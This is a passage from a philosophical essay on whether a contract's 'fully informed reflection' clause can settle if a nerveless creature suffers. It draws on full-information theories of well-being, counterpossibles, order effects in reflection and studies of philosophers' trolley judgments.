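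An informed person's desires for herself can also be a poor guide to what suits the actual person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an uneducated laborer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. That self's desire for hard problems has little to do with a good life for the laborer. Peter Railton's 1986 account therefore makes the informed self an adviser. What matters on this account is what someone "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" would want his actual self to want. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels ill. The informed Lonnie knows that clear liquids will help and milk won't, so he wants the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids.

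Brandt and Railton were defining a person's good, whereas Hesketh and Dacosta were defining a word. Railton's device carries over well, since the informed pair can advise on the actual mat and the actual agreement, just as a competent Brother Fox could consider the unconscious man in the hospital. David Enoch's objection carries over less well. He asks why anyone who thinks our desires make things good for us should want to correct those desires first. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to charge your watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading made it that time, you would have no such reason. The parties to an agreement don't have to answer Enoch, because they can defer to whomever they like.

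Sobel's reply to Enoch does help explain why they might want to defer to informed people. He says a desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not really a desire for that thing. Similarly, if Hesketh imagined the mat as a kind of seaweed, her verdict wouldn't really be about the mat.

The clause also seems to require less than a theory of well-being does, since it calls for one judgment about one creature rather than a ranking of whole lives. But judging whether the mat suffers may require knowing what it is like to be the mat, if it is like anything, and several objections to full information concern this kind of knowledge.

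### Living many lives

Sobel had himself raised one of these objections in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), where he asked how one person could know what each of her possible lives would be like. In *Against utilitarianism*, the essayist Gwern reconstructs the argument as a series of choices. If the informed person doesn't live these lives, she misses whatever only experience can reveal. If she does, she either remembers each life when she starts the next or forgets it.

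Suppose she remembers her earlier lives. In Sobel's example, someone who has already had many first kisses, in many lives, can't experience another one as a person who has never kissed anyone would. So she learns only what her later lives are like for somebody with a great deal of experience.

Now suppose she forgets. Each kiss is then a real first kiss, but she eventually has to compare the lives, and she can't do that while she remembers only one. If her memories return at the end, she has to weigh the lives from some point of view, and the people she was in them may have disagreed about which was best. Sobel also suggested that taking in so much might drive her mad, or that she might find her actual self so pathetic that she wished it dead. Gwern dismisses these last two worries as anthropomorphism, since an idealized judge needn't have human weaknesses.

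The mat is a harder case than the kiss. If Hesketh remembers being a calf and a prisoner when she becomes the mat, she has memories that no mat has. If she forgets those lives, she presumably also loses the concept of suffering, and can't ask whether it applies to her state. Back in the farmhouse, she has to rely on a human memory of a state she was in when she had no nerves.

One reply is that she doesn't need the experience. Gwern describes a 2006 thesis in which Anton Tupa argues that someone can assess a life perfectly well without adopting its point of view, because knowing what something is like isn't evaluative in any important sense. This is plausible for many choices between lives, since a person can know that prison would be bad for her without going there. It is less helpful with the mat, because the trustees disagree about whether its states feel bad at all. It would help if suffering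 were a matter of what a creature does to avoid a state, but Hesketh and Dacosta would also have to decide whether to understand the word that way.

Another reply is that the informed judge doesn't have to be perfect. Stephen Campbell, in another 2006 thesis that Gwern discusses, has the judge compare lives two at a time and accepts a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. He points out that we have the same difficulty comparing flavors of ice cream. Gwern also drops the requirement that the judge never err, arguing that we could construct situations in which any moral system might err.

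This reply works if the judge is trying to discover something true independently of her. It is less clear that it works for a reflection clause, because where the facts leave the use of "suffering" open, the parties' conclusion is supposed to settle it. If a nearly informed Hesketh disagreed with a fully informed one, she would be a different judge, not one who had made a small error about a fact they were both investigating, and the trustees would need a reason to listen to her.

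### Is the informed person still Hesketh?

Connie Rosati made two further objections in 1995. Norlin (1995) illustrates the first with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how this makes them feel, her informed self must empathize with them. But if the woman herself has no empathy, she may not care what her empathetic self wants for her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate would like her to.

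The objection is weaker against an agreement, because Hesketh gave the informed pair authority when she signed, but her reason for doing so still matters. Shemmer notes that Rosati herself was willing to accept the informed person's authority if that person still addresses the concerns that led us to seek a better-informed view. If Hesketh deferred to her informed self because she cared about animals and knew little about them, an informed self who no longer cared about animals would be a poor choice of judge. Beaulieu (1997) answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her motivations. If Hesketh wanted to be more compassionate than she was, a more compassionate Hesketh would not be a stranger to her. Her letters could show whether she had this ideal.

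Rosati's second objection is that no single coherent person could be fully informed. You can compare licorice ice cream with peach because eating one doesn't change your tastes. Choosing whether to become someone who notices other people's feelings or someone who stubbornly ignores them is different, because you can't fully appreciate either life unless you already have the right character for it. Someone who could appreciate both would, according to Rosati, have to be so much of a chameleon that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer one of them. Hesketh could breed cattle for slaughter partly because she didn't dwell on what the calves felt. Her informed self would have to know both how things seem to a breeder like that and how they seem to someone who can't bear to hear a calf cry, and it isn't obvious which temperament she would use to judge the mat. (The philosopher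 Joe Carlsmith has imagined an idealized self the size of a galaxy, which makes the question harder to ignore.)

Norlin seems right that Rosati shows only that a fully informed adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. But as Shemmer points out, even a possible adviser needs some standard for deciding what to recommend. If your informed self wanted a life of leisure for himself and hard work for you, we would suspect him of wanting you to suffer. We can't solve this by requiring him to be benevolent, because benevolence is concern for a person's well-being, which the theory was supposed to define. A theory of an agreement's meaning can mention benevolence without being circular, but the informed Hesketh still needs to know whether to report how she would now use the word "suffering" or how the woman who signed in 1890 ought to use it.

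Shemmer proposes that the informed self should give advice only if someone the actual person reasonably trusts could see why it is justified. In his example, the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that his information permits but doesn't require. The informed self would like the actual person to convert too, but that would be unreasonable from the actual person's perspective. Shemmer thinks an account built on this idea gives determinate answers but doesn't match our ordinary idea of well-being. The mismatch is no problem for the trustees, who aren't asking what is good for Hesketh. A determinate answer would be welcome, but the account may not give one about the mat. Shemmer's constraint stops an informed Hesketh from protecting the mat because of a religious conversion, but it doesn't help if Hesketh could reasonably have accepted either verdict.

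### Equally informed and still divided

David Velleman objected in 1988 that Brandt's test doesn't specify how to represent the facts. Different representations of the same facts can affect a person's desires differently. Suppose one dossier contains a slow-motion film of the mat pulling away from a blade, and another contains a chart of the chemical changes that cause this. Both might be complete and accurate, but Hesketh could easily be moved by the first and not by the second. Requiring vividness doesn't settle which one to use, since what is vivid to a cattle breeder may not be vivid to a chemist. If Hesketh gets both, someone still has to choose which comes first and how long she spends on each.

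Velleman's objection is a bigger problem for drafters than Sobel's, because it applies even to someone who has only a little to learn. It also raises the question of which effects of information ought to count. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) imagines that learning all the facts about snails would make people want to count blades of grass. This would show something odd about human psychology, but it wouldn't make counting grass good for anyone. A commenter replies that informed people would know where the desire came from and might well resist it. Similarly, Hesketh might say that the mat is judged less favourably only because a film of an injury made her feel sick. If she knew this, she might discount her reaction, though people don't always manage to.

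Don Loeb's 1995 objections are more practical. As Gwern reports them, a person might need several lifetimes to learn enough, and her judgments might keep changing as new information came in. If we limit her to the science of her day, what is good for her depends implausibly on when she lives. The obvious response is that an idealized person could learn much faster than we can. Loeb replies by appealing to the laws of psychology, and Gwern answers that human psychology is only one of many that the laws of physics allow. Dependence on a date is also less of a problem for an agreement than for a theory of the good. The parties have to choose which year's science to rely on, but they can choose 1890 or whatever year the dispute arises.

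If equally good ways of informing Hesketh lead to different verdicts, there may be several informed versions of her equally close to the actual one. A commenter on Gwern's essay suggests that this needn't be a problem for the theory. If some of your closest informed selves recommend life A and others recommend life B, perhaps the two lives are incomparable, meaning there is no fact about which would be better for you. A theory of well-being needn't rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of "bald" shouldn't draw a sharp line between two heads that differ by a few hairs.

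This is an attractive suggestion about well-being. Applied to the reserve, it implies that the mat is a borderline case of what the parties meant by suffering. That would be a discovery only if the informed versions of Hesketh disagree because of something about the mat. If the versions who saw the film say yes and the ones who saw the chart say no, the disagreement may reflect the difference between films and charts. Either way, the trustees would have to permit or forbid the harvest.

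### Changing the attitude by asking about it

Even a fully coherent informed Hesketh could mislead the trustees. Making a conditional's antecedent true can change the attitude the conditional was supposed to reveal. An account that overlooks this commits the conditional fallacy. Suppose something is good for you only if you would want it for yourself when fully informed. Then what you would learn from a biology course can never make it good for you, because a fully informed person has nothing to learn from it. Railton's device solves this problem, since your informed self can want the actual you to take the course.

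*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* describes a case where the problem recurs. A man's strongest desire is to die if he ever becomes stupider than he was. His informed self is brilliant and has the same desire. Asked what he would want if he found himself in the actual man's condition, the informed self says he would want to die, because that would be a steep decline for him, though the actual man hasn't declined at all.

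The philosopher Liz Harman suggested two solutions in discussion. One is to keep the desire fixed on the actual man, so that the informed self wants only to be no stupider than *him*. The other is to ask the informed self what he wants, supposing that he is, and always has been, in the actual man's condition.

Harman's first solution would help if Hesketh thought of suffering as any state about as bad as the worst she had felt. An informed Hesketh with first-hand knowledge of every creature's experience might have felt far worse, and so might require a state to be far worse before she counted it as suffering. The trustees should use the worst state the actual Hesketh had felt as the standard.

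The case is harder if Hesketh was cautious and treated an animal as being in pain whenever she couldn't tell whether it was. If, with full information, she could always tell, she would never need this rule, and we could learn nothing about it from her verdicts. We could use Harman's second solution and ask her to suppose that she can't tell, but that would restore the ignorance the clause was meant to remove. Drafters who want to preserve the parties' caution would do better to write it into the agreement as a separate rule.

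### What if full information is impossible?

According to Shemmer, Sobel and Rosati's central objection is that a fully informed person would have to occupy conflicting points of view at once, which is impossible. He thinks the argument succeeds against Railton's account as usually stated. If he is right, the reflection clause contains a counterpossible, a counterfactual whose antecedent could not have been true.

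The clause is a counterpossible only if full information is impossible in a strong sense. In *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, Williamson explains that the relevant kind of possibility is the most inclusive objective kind, which covers anything that could have been so, however far-fetched. A mind that breaks the laws of human psychology is possible in this sense, so Loeb's practical obstacles don't make the clause a counterpossible. A contradiction would make it one, such as experiencing a kiss as someone who has never kissed anyone while remembering earlier kisses. Whether full information requires anything like this depends on whether it includes first-hand knowledge of every experience or only the ability to imagine each one accurately. The impossibility is therefore unproven, but a drafter who writes "fully informed" without qualification risks making the clause a counterpossible.

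On the standard theories, every counterpossible is true, and Williamson gives a short argument for this. If A could not have been true without C, then C would have been true if A had been. And if A could not have been true at all, then it could not have been true without C, whatever C is. So when A is impossible, every conditional of the form "if A had been true, C would have been true" is true.

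He reaches the same result by thinking about possible worlds. Whether a counterfactual is true should depend only on worlds where its antecedent is true. If there are no such worlds, nothing distinguishes one counterpossible from another, so they are either all true or all false. But "if A had been the case, A would have been the case" is surely true even when A is impossible, so they are all true.

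If full information is impossible, then both conditionals about the mat are true, and so is the claim that Hesketh and Dacosta would have concluded that the mat is a bishop. When equally close informed versions of the parties disagree, both conditionals are false on Lewis's theory, and neither side can win by citing one. Here the trustees and the harvesting company can each cite a true conditional, and the agreement's definition of suffering both includes and excludes the mat.

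Many philosophers think this shows that the standard theories are wrong. Squaring the circle is impossible, but it still seems false that if Hobbes had secretly done it, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared, and true that they wouldn't have. Williamson thinks a fallible rule of thumb misleads us. When two counterfactuals have the same antecedent and opposite consequents, we accept one only if we reject the other. The rule works whenever the antecedent is possible, so we rarely notice that it fails when the antecedent is impossible.

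He also holds that counterpossibles can be informative on his view. Suppose you aren't sure whether Plato and Socrates were the same person, and someone you trust says that if they had been, 2 + 2 would have been 5. You can infer that they could not have been the same person. A trustee who became convinced of both conditionals about the mat could likewise infer that no one could have satisfied the clause's condition, but would learn nothing about the mat.

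The main alternative adds impossible worlds, in which things happen that could not have happened. On this view, as Bjerring explains in *On Counterpossibles*, a counterfactual is true, roughly, if its consequent is true in the closest worlds where its antecedent is true, whether or not those worlds are possible. In the closest worlds where Hobbes squares the circle, mathematicians are surprised and sick children on the other side of the world are not thrilled. This fits most people's intuitions, but accepting it means giving up the first step of Williamson's short argument.

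Appealing to impossible worlds would keep both verdicts on the mat from being automatically true, but it would probably not determine which one is true. The Hobbes example works because his geometry has nothing to do with the children, so we can hold everything about them fixed. In the reserve case, the impossible thing is Hesketh's own state of mind, and the verdict is supposed to come from that same mind, so we know very little about what to hold fixed.

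Bjerring also argues that the usual version of the theory, in which each world contains, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation, gives the wrong results for many counterpossibles. The theory can avoid this by letting impossible worlds leave some sentences without a truth value, as Daniel Nolan's version allows. But then the sentence "Hesketh concludes that the mat suffers" could lack a truth value too.

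### Asking for less

Drafters can avoid counterpossibles by not requiring full information. But if the clause required only that the parties be "better informed than they were", it would face something like Lewis's problem with the line longer than an inch, because the closest worlds might be ones where Hesketh has read just one more pamphlet.

Norlin suggests a more demanding standard, under which a person would know everything she is capable of knowing instead of everything about her options. This sounds possible by definition, but Sobel's example of first kisses raises a difficulty. Hesketh might be able to learn what each of two lives is like without being able to know both at once. The clause would then have to specify which kind of capability it means.

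Kelley, in *Cognitive Naturalism in Metaethics*, defines something as good relative to a person if she would respond positively to it after adequately considering enough facts that considering any more wouldn't change her response from positive to something else. She therefore doesn't have to know every fact. For the reserve, this would mean informing Hesketh until no further fact about the mat could change her verdict. But there may be no such point, if she would keep changing her mind. There may also be more than one, since she might settle permanently on "yes" after learning one set of facts and permanently on "no" after learning another. Experiments on the order in which people learn things bear on how likely this is.

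A third approach is to expect only a reasonable amount of information and reflection. Some idealization is necessary, as Bernard Williams showed with the example of a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix tonic with petrol that he believes is gin. The man has no reason to drink the mixture, even though he thinks he does. The philosopher Gerald Gaus requires far less than full information. He holds that a person has a reason if a "respectable amount" of good reasoning would lead her to it.

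Tyndal, in *Moderate Idealization and Information Acquisition Responsibilities*, objects that Gaus doesn't say which information a person is supposed to have. In one of Gaus's examples, a bridge looks unsafe, but a civil engineer who has just studied it has good reason to cross. The engineer's advantage comes from studying the bridge, and longer reasoning wouldn't have supplied it. We readily say that someone has a reason she would have found by opening her mail, but we hesitate if finding it would have required mastering electromagnetic theory. Tyndal thinks we need a standard for drawing this line.

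An agreement can stipulate where to draw the line. The drafters could specify a dossier of everything that a named scientific body has established about the creature, in both words and film, with equal time for each. Somebody would still have to compile it, and the harvesting company would no doubt have opinions about what the film should show. Sobel would object that an idealization loses its best rationale to the extent that it can't guarantee a perfect forecast, and no dossier can guarantee that Hesketh will know what it is like to be the mat. But the trustees don't know what it is like either. If Hesketh had the same evidence as they do, any remaining difference between her verdict and theirs would probably come from what she cared about and how she reasoned. The drafters wanted later knowledge to count without letting later people's values replace the parties' own, and a good dossier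 may be enough for that.

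## Does the order or method of reflection change the conclusion?

A dossier specifies what Hesketh and Dacosta would know, but they could think it over in different ways. Hesketh could begin with the chapter on the mat's behavior or with the one on its lack of nerves. If a choice like this would change her conclusion, it is procedure-dependent, meaning that it depends on the order, method or setting of her reflection. Worlds where she reflects in these different ways may well tie for closest, and then the trustees can get no determinate verdict from the clause.

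Hesketh's conclusion may depend on the order in which she meets the considerations and on her rule for resolving conflicts. When a principle she accepts clashes with her judgment about a particular animal, she has to give one up, and people differ over which. The setting can matter too, including how tired she is, who is with her and, as Velleman's objection suggests, whether a film or a chart presents the facts. Drafters can fix the order by numbering the chapters, but the rule is harder to fix, because telling her which convictions to give up comes close to telling her what to conclude.

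### Three inclinations that cannot all survive

*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (Christian List, 2004) shows exactly when order can matter to someone who makes only valid inferences. In the model, a person considers a set of logically connected propositions one at a time. Her initial disposition on each is the verdict she would give if she considered it alone. If the propositions she has already accepted imply a verdict on the new one, she adopts that verdict, even against her disposition. Otherwise she follows her disposition. List calls this rule priority to the past.

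Suppose Hesketh considers three propositions:

- *p*: Whether a creature suffers depends on how it behaves, not on what it is made of.
- *If p, then q*: If that is so, the mat suffers.
- *q*: The mat suffers.

*p* and the conditional both seem right to her when she considers them separately. But she is inclined to reject *q*, because it seems absurd that something without nerves could suffer.

If she considers them in the order above, she accepts *p* and then the conditional. Together they entail *q*, so she then has to accept that the mat suffers. If she instead starts with *q*, she rejects it, as she is inclined to, and then accepts *p*. She then has to reject the conditional, because it can't be true if *p* is true and *q* is false. She ends up believing that the mat doesn't suffer, even though her information and inclinations were the same both times.

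Hesketh can consider the three propositions in six orders. Under priority to the past, she gives up her inclination on whichever one comes last, so in two of the orders she concludes that the mat suffers, and in the other four she concludes that it doesn't. List also mentions the opposite rule, priority to the present, under which she keeps her latest inclination and revises something she accepted earlier. The two rules can lead to different verdicts for the same order.

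| Considered last | Earlier commitments win | Latest inclination wins |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | The mat suffers | The mat does not suffer |
| *p* | The mat does not suffer | Depends on what she gives up |
| *If p, then q* | The mat does not suffer | Depends on what she gives up |

In the 2002 working-paper version, List gives the example of someone who finds it plausible that young people should be free to plan their own lives, and that this freedom rules out compulsory national service. He also finds it plausible that national service reduces youth crime, and that reducing crime would justify it. He concludes that national service is unjustified if he starts with freedom, but justified if he starts with crime.

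List proves that, under priority to the past, two orders can lead to opposite verdicts on a proposition if and only if the person is initially disposed to accept one consistent set of propositions that entails it and another consistent set that entails its negation. In Hesketh's case, *p* and the conditional entail *q*, while her inclination to reject *q* supplies its negation. She never has to accept and reject the same sentence at once, so she might not notice the conflict until she considered the three propositions together.

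Order can also matter in a milder way when her dispositions are consistent but incomplete. Suppose she is inclined to accept *p* and the conditional but has no inclination about *q*. She accepts *q* if it comes last, but if it comes first, she passes over it and never returns. Going through the list a second time would fix this, but it wouldn't fix the more serious conflict, because under priority to the past the second pass would only confirm the commitments she made in the first.

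Neither problem arises for a person whose dispositions are consistent and who is disposed to accept everything they imply. Information alone may not make Hesketh such a person, because it removes only the conflicts that come from factual mistakes. She could know all of the mat's biology and still be drawn both to a principle about behavior and to the conviction that things without nerves can't suffer. Reflection is supposed to resolve that conflict, but List showed that the resolution can depend on where she starts.

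It is less clear that a careful thinker would follow priority to the past. List thinks the rule is most plausible for courts bound by precedent, for governments that would lose credibility by reversing themselves, and for cases where earlier propositions in the order are the weightier ones. In that last case the order comes from the person's own convictions and isn't arbitrary. But nothing binds Hesketh to what she thought after the first chapter, and if she notices a conflict in the last one she can go back. She would still have to decide what to give up, and the theorem doesn't say whether the order of the chapters would influence that decision. It does give the trustees a reason to be wary of anyone who offers to arrange the chapters, since List shows that whoever sets the order can sometimes choose the outcome. (Groups can have the same problem even when every member is consistent, which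 is related to the way majority votes can run in circles.)

### Simulated reflection

Most philosophers picture reflection as going back and forth. In reflective equilibrium, a method Nelson Goodman and John Rawls made famous, a person starts with judgments about a topic and looks for principles that account for them. She then revises the judgments that don't fit, revises the principles, and continues until the two agree.

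Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned this description into a model that a computer can run. A topic is a fixed stock of sentences with logical links between them. A simulated person has a set of commitments and a theory, both drawn from that stock, and a formula gives each combination a score:

> score = (*a* × account) + (*s* × systematicity) + (*f* × faithfulness)

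Account is higher the more closely the theory's implications match the commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply many sentences. Faithfulness is higher when more of the person's initial commitments survive. The weights *a*, *s* and *f* add up to one. The computer finds the theory that scores best given the current commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats these steps until nothing changes.

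In one of their examples, the person starts with five commitments. Two follow only from one principle, two only from a rival principle, and one from both. Each principle also contradicts one of the commitments that follow only from its rival. With weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10, two final states tie for the best score, one built around each principle, and the simulation reaches one or the other depending on how it randomly breaks ties. If the person starts with the opposite of just one of the five commitments, the tie disappears. Hesketh would face such a tie if about half of her judgments about animals fitted a principle about behavior, the rest fitted a principle about nerves, and nothing else favored either.

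Beisbart and colleagues also ran the model from 500 random starting points, and 95% of the runs ended in a state with the best possible score. With 500 random choices of weights, 88% did. This suggests that the back-and-forth process is good at finding a best state, but not that there is only one. They leave open whether the weights are set by the method, depend on the topic, or are up to each person. If Hesketh may choose her own, she might reach one verdict by giving most weight to simple principles and another by giving most weight to her first judgments.

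Later simulations with the same model bear on whether reflection makes views converge. They covered 13,000 randomly generated topics of seven sentences each (plus their negations), with two random starting points per topic and weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, in which the score is the best possible and the theory implies all of the commitments and nothing else. Of these, 10,440 (77%) led to only one. In 2,444 topics, each of the two starting points led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of those topics (27%) both led to the same one.

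The 77% is the more relevant figure for Hesketh, because it concerns one person with one set of initial views, but it is probably too high for her. The computer compares all possible theories at every step, so the order in which considerations come to mind can't affect the result, and the same starting point can lead to different results only through ties. Hesketh would compare only the theories that occurred to her. A realistic topic also has far more than seven sentences, which leaves more room for ties.

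Even where people don't end up with the same view, reflection may bring them closer. In the same simulations, only 7% of the pairs of starting views were compatible, meaning that someone could hold both without contradiction, compared with 31% of the pairs of final views. Further simulations covered every possible set of initial commitments on 30 topics. In the median topic, the 870 starting points that led to a full equilibrium led to only 22 different ones, so reflection eliminated most of the initial variety. But it left disagreement about every sentence in all 30 topics, with at least one equilibrium containing the sentence and at least one containing its negation. If these simulations are any guide, we can't work out what view of the mat reflection would lead to without knowing a good deal about where Hesketh would have started.

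In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a model in which simulated agents consider cases one at a time, as people usually do. Each case is a string of five yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a central case and a limit on how much other cases may differ from it and still be included. For some cases, the agent has an intuition about whether the principle should include them. When an intuition clashes with the principle, the agent can change the central case, change the limit, suppress the intuition or postpone the decision.

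Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated communities of ten agents who reflected separately. When the agents had little in common at the start, they ended up with close to ten different equilibria on average. Giving them all the same initial principle helped, but they still drifted apart. They did so more when they had intuitions about more of the cases, because each conflict between an intuition and the principle was another opportunity to change the principle. The agents did well at reaching a shared equilibrium only when they started with the same principle, used the same strategy for resolving conflicts, agreed on which features mattered most, had intuitions about the same proportion of cases and took the cases in the same order.

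These results seem worse for convergence than the earlier ones, but a simplifying assumption may explain part of the difference. An agent never reconsiders a case after accepting or rejecting it, so its early decisions permanently constrain its principle, much as they do under List's priority to the past. Baumgaertner and Lassiter made this assumption to ensure that every agent would reach an equilibrium. The assumption doesn't fit someone who can change her mind about the first chapter on the eightieth day, and the results of a model that allowed this might depend less on order.

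### Philosophers and runaway trains

Simulations can't show how much order matters to real people. Professional philosophers are good subjects for testing this, because they have more practice than most people at reflecting on unusual cases. For *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave pairs of moral scenarios in different orders to philosophers, other academics and non-academics. In one scenario, Switch, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person instead of five. In another, Push, someone saves the five by pushing a person into the trolley's path. Participants rated how good or bad each action was, and many more gave the two actions the same rating if they had seen Push first.

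| Same rating for Switch and Push | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics outside philosophy | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The order of the scenarios also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers endorsed. The doctrine of double effect holds, roughly, that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. It would justify treating Push as worse than Switch. Of the philosophers who saw the scenarios in one order, 62% then endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw them in the other order.

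Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tried to reduce the effect. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and imagine different versions of each scenario, and made that half wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

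The order effect persisted. On a seven-point scale of moral badness, participants gave Switch an average of 3.2 when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. The average for Push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. When Switch came first, 24% of participants gave the two the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. Philosophers were about as susceptible to the effect as other participants.

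Wording also affected the philosophers' choices. In another scenario, participants chose between a plan that was certain to save some of the people in danger and a gamble that might save all of them or none. 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would die, but only 32% did when the same outcomes were described by how many would be saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

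Encouraging people to reflect changed how they answered. It raised the median time they spent on the first trolley scenario from 49 seconds to 98, and it made them less likely to give the two trolley scenarios the same rating (39% did, compared with 54% of those not encouraged to reflect). But it didn't detectably reduce the effect of order or wording, and the sample was large enough that Schwitzgebel and Cushman would very probably have noticed even a small reduction.

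Knowing about the bias didn't seem to help either. Most of the philosophers said they were familiar with framing effects (the influence of wording), and some claimed expertise, but the wording influenced them about as much as it influenced the others. This weakens the suggestion that an informed Hesketh would discount her reaction to a film because she knew that films affect people. The order effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley cases, although these comparisons involved fewer people and are less reliable.

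One of the earlier findings failed to replicate. In 2015, philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect at about the same rate whether Switch came first (59%) or second (62%). However, the new experiment differed from the old one in several ways, and only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original, too few for a proper comparison. Philosophers' endorsement of a principle about harming people face to face did shift with the version of the scenario they had seen, so their principles weren't entirely stable. But there is less evidence that order changes principles than that it changes judgments about cases.

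The effect of order on judgments about cases has held up better. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, later work has confirmed that philosophers are as prone to it as other people. There is also some evidence that the setting matters. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite an experiment by Tobia, Chapman and Stich in which the smell of Lysol influenced philosophers' moral judgments about as much as other people's, though in a different direction.

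### From a minute to ninety days

These experiments compare groups of people who saw the scenarios in different orders, so we can't use them to identify which individuals the order affected. If each participant had a definite answer that she would have given in each order, the shift from 24% to 45% implies that the order made a difference to at least 21% of them. The other 79% might have given the same answer either way, or the order might have affected many of them in opposite directions, so that their changes cancelled out. The results therefore show that order affects some people's judgments, but not whether it affects most people's.

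The bigger limitation is that participants who were told to reflect typically spent only about a minute and a half on the first trolley scenario, and nobody checked what they thought a month later. Someone who judged Switch harshly because she had just read Push might return to her usual opinion after considering a dozen other cases. Or she might spend the month finding arguments for the judgment that the order produced, and become more confident in it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found their results surprising, and said they were still inclined to think that people with enough expertise wouldn't be much swayed, at least if they had stable opinions and answered reflectively. That may be right, but their experiments don't support it.

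More time might not lead to a stable view. A 2013 comment on *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* points out that a person's moral judgments could settle in different places depending on the order in which she considers arguments. They could also keep changing indefinitely as she goes back over the same arguments. If Hesketh's judgments kept changing in this way, a clause that gave her ninety days would still produce a verdict, provided she had one on the last day, but it might differ from the one she would have given a week earlier. A clause that let her reflect for as long as she liked would produce no final verdict.

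Some findings do favor convergence. Judgments about Push barely changed, and philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect was steady in the larger experiment. In the simulations based on Beisbart and colleagues' model, a single starting point usually led to a single equilibrium, and people who started with incompatible views sometimes ended with compatible ones. The order effects don't show that reflection can lead anyone to any conclusion. Hesketh, for example, would presumably have concluded that an injured calf suffers whichever chapter she read first.

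But order had its largest effect on Switch, where people's judgments were less firmly fixed, and judgments about the mat are probably more like those about Switch than those about Push. Someone who had just thought about an injured calf might notice how much the mat behaves like the calf, while someone who had just thought about a turnip might notice that the mat, like the turnip, has no nerves. Nobody has tested this with nerveless animals, and ninety days might be long enough for the effect to wear off. But the trustees have no good reason yet to assume that it would, and they can't assume that Hesketh would have reached the same verdict regardless of the order in which she read the dossier, unless the parties' own standards favor one way of reflecting over the others.

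## Can the parties' own standards pick out the right procedure?

If Hesketh would have reached opposite verdicts by reading the chapters in different orders, the trustees need a reason to prefer one order. Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who imagined the galaxy-sized self, has considered three possible reasons for preferring one idealization procedure. It might be the best regardless of what anyone thinks of it, the one the person actually endorses, or the one she would endorse after idealization. He finds problems with all three.

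Carlsmith examines the view that what is valuable, relative to you, is whatever an idealized version of you would value. A reflection clause treats a word's meaning in much the same way. The parties' conclusion is supposed to settle what the facts leave open, so the trustees can't choose a procedure based on how often it has been right about creatures like the mat.

They still have to exclude some procedures, because a blow to the head could change Hesketh's mind too. Carlsmith's harder example is a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel may consider it brainwashing, but if she reads it, she will think it showed her the truth. One possible test excludes persuasion that would have worked whatever its message. But this test would count against ordinary attachments, since people grow fond of whichever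 town they grow up in, and it would not exclude the novel, which works because of its content.

### A procedure that is best for everyone

Full information is the most natural candidate for a procedure that is best regardless of anyone's attitudes. It prevents mistakes such as caring about a puppy's happiness when the puppy is really a robot that feels nothing. Carlsmith also sees some force in the thought that a fully informed person has no reason to put off deciding, because she has nothing left to learn about the world.

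But even a fully informed Hesketh could be torn between behavior and nerves, and she would still have to decide. If knowing a few facts isn't enough to resolve such conflicts, it is hard to see why knowing all of them would be. She might borrow standards from science, where people can check which methods work, and give simple principles a lot of weight. But Carlsmith asks why standards that work where there is an independent truth should apply where there isn't one. Simple theories may succeed in physics because the physical world is simple, but that is no reason to expect Hesketh's idea of suffering to be simple.

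We could also require Hesketh to be calm, unbiased and imaginative, but we would have to justify those requirements too. Carlsmith asks, "Why a cool hour, instead of a hot one?" Hesketh might dismiss the mat's reaction to a blade when calm and take it seriously when upset. We can't call either response a bias without some standard for what she ought to have concluded.

The galaxy-sized self makes full information look even less attractive. Carlsmith imagines that this self wants to fill the world with tiny machines that bounce light around in complicated patterns. It can't explain the appeal to anyone with an ordinary brain, except to say that the result is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. It thinks that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same process, but he would also agree if he were brainwashed.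 He adds that we could in principle turn an ant into a vast, fully informed mind, but few people would think that this mind's opinions showed what the ant really valued.

### Reading a meaning off an enlarged mind

Philosophers of language have had a similar argument about the word "plus". In his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now calculates that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she always meant "quus", a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Her past sums fit both functions. The sceptic asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus.

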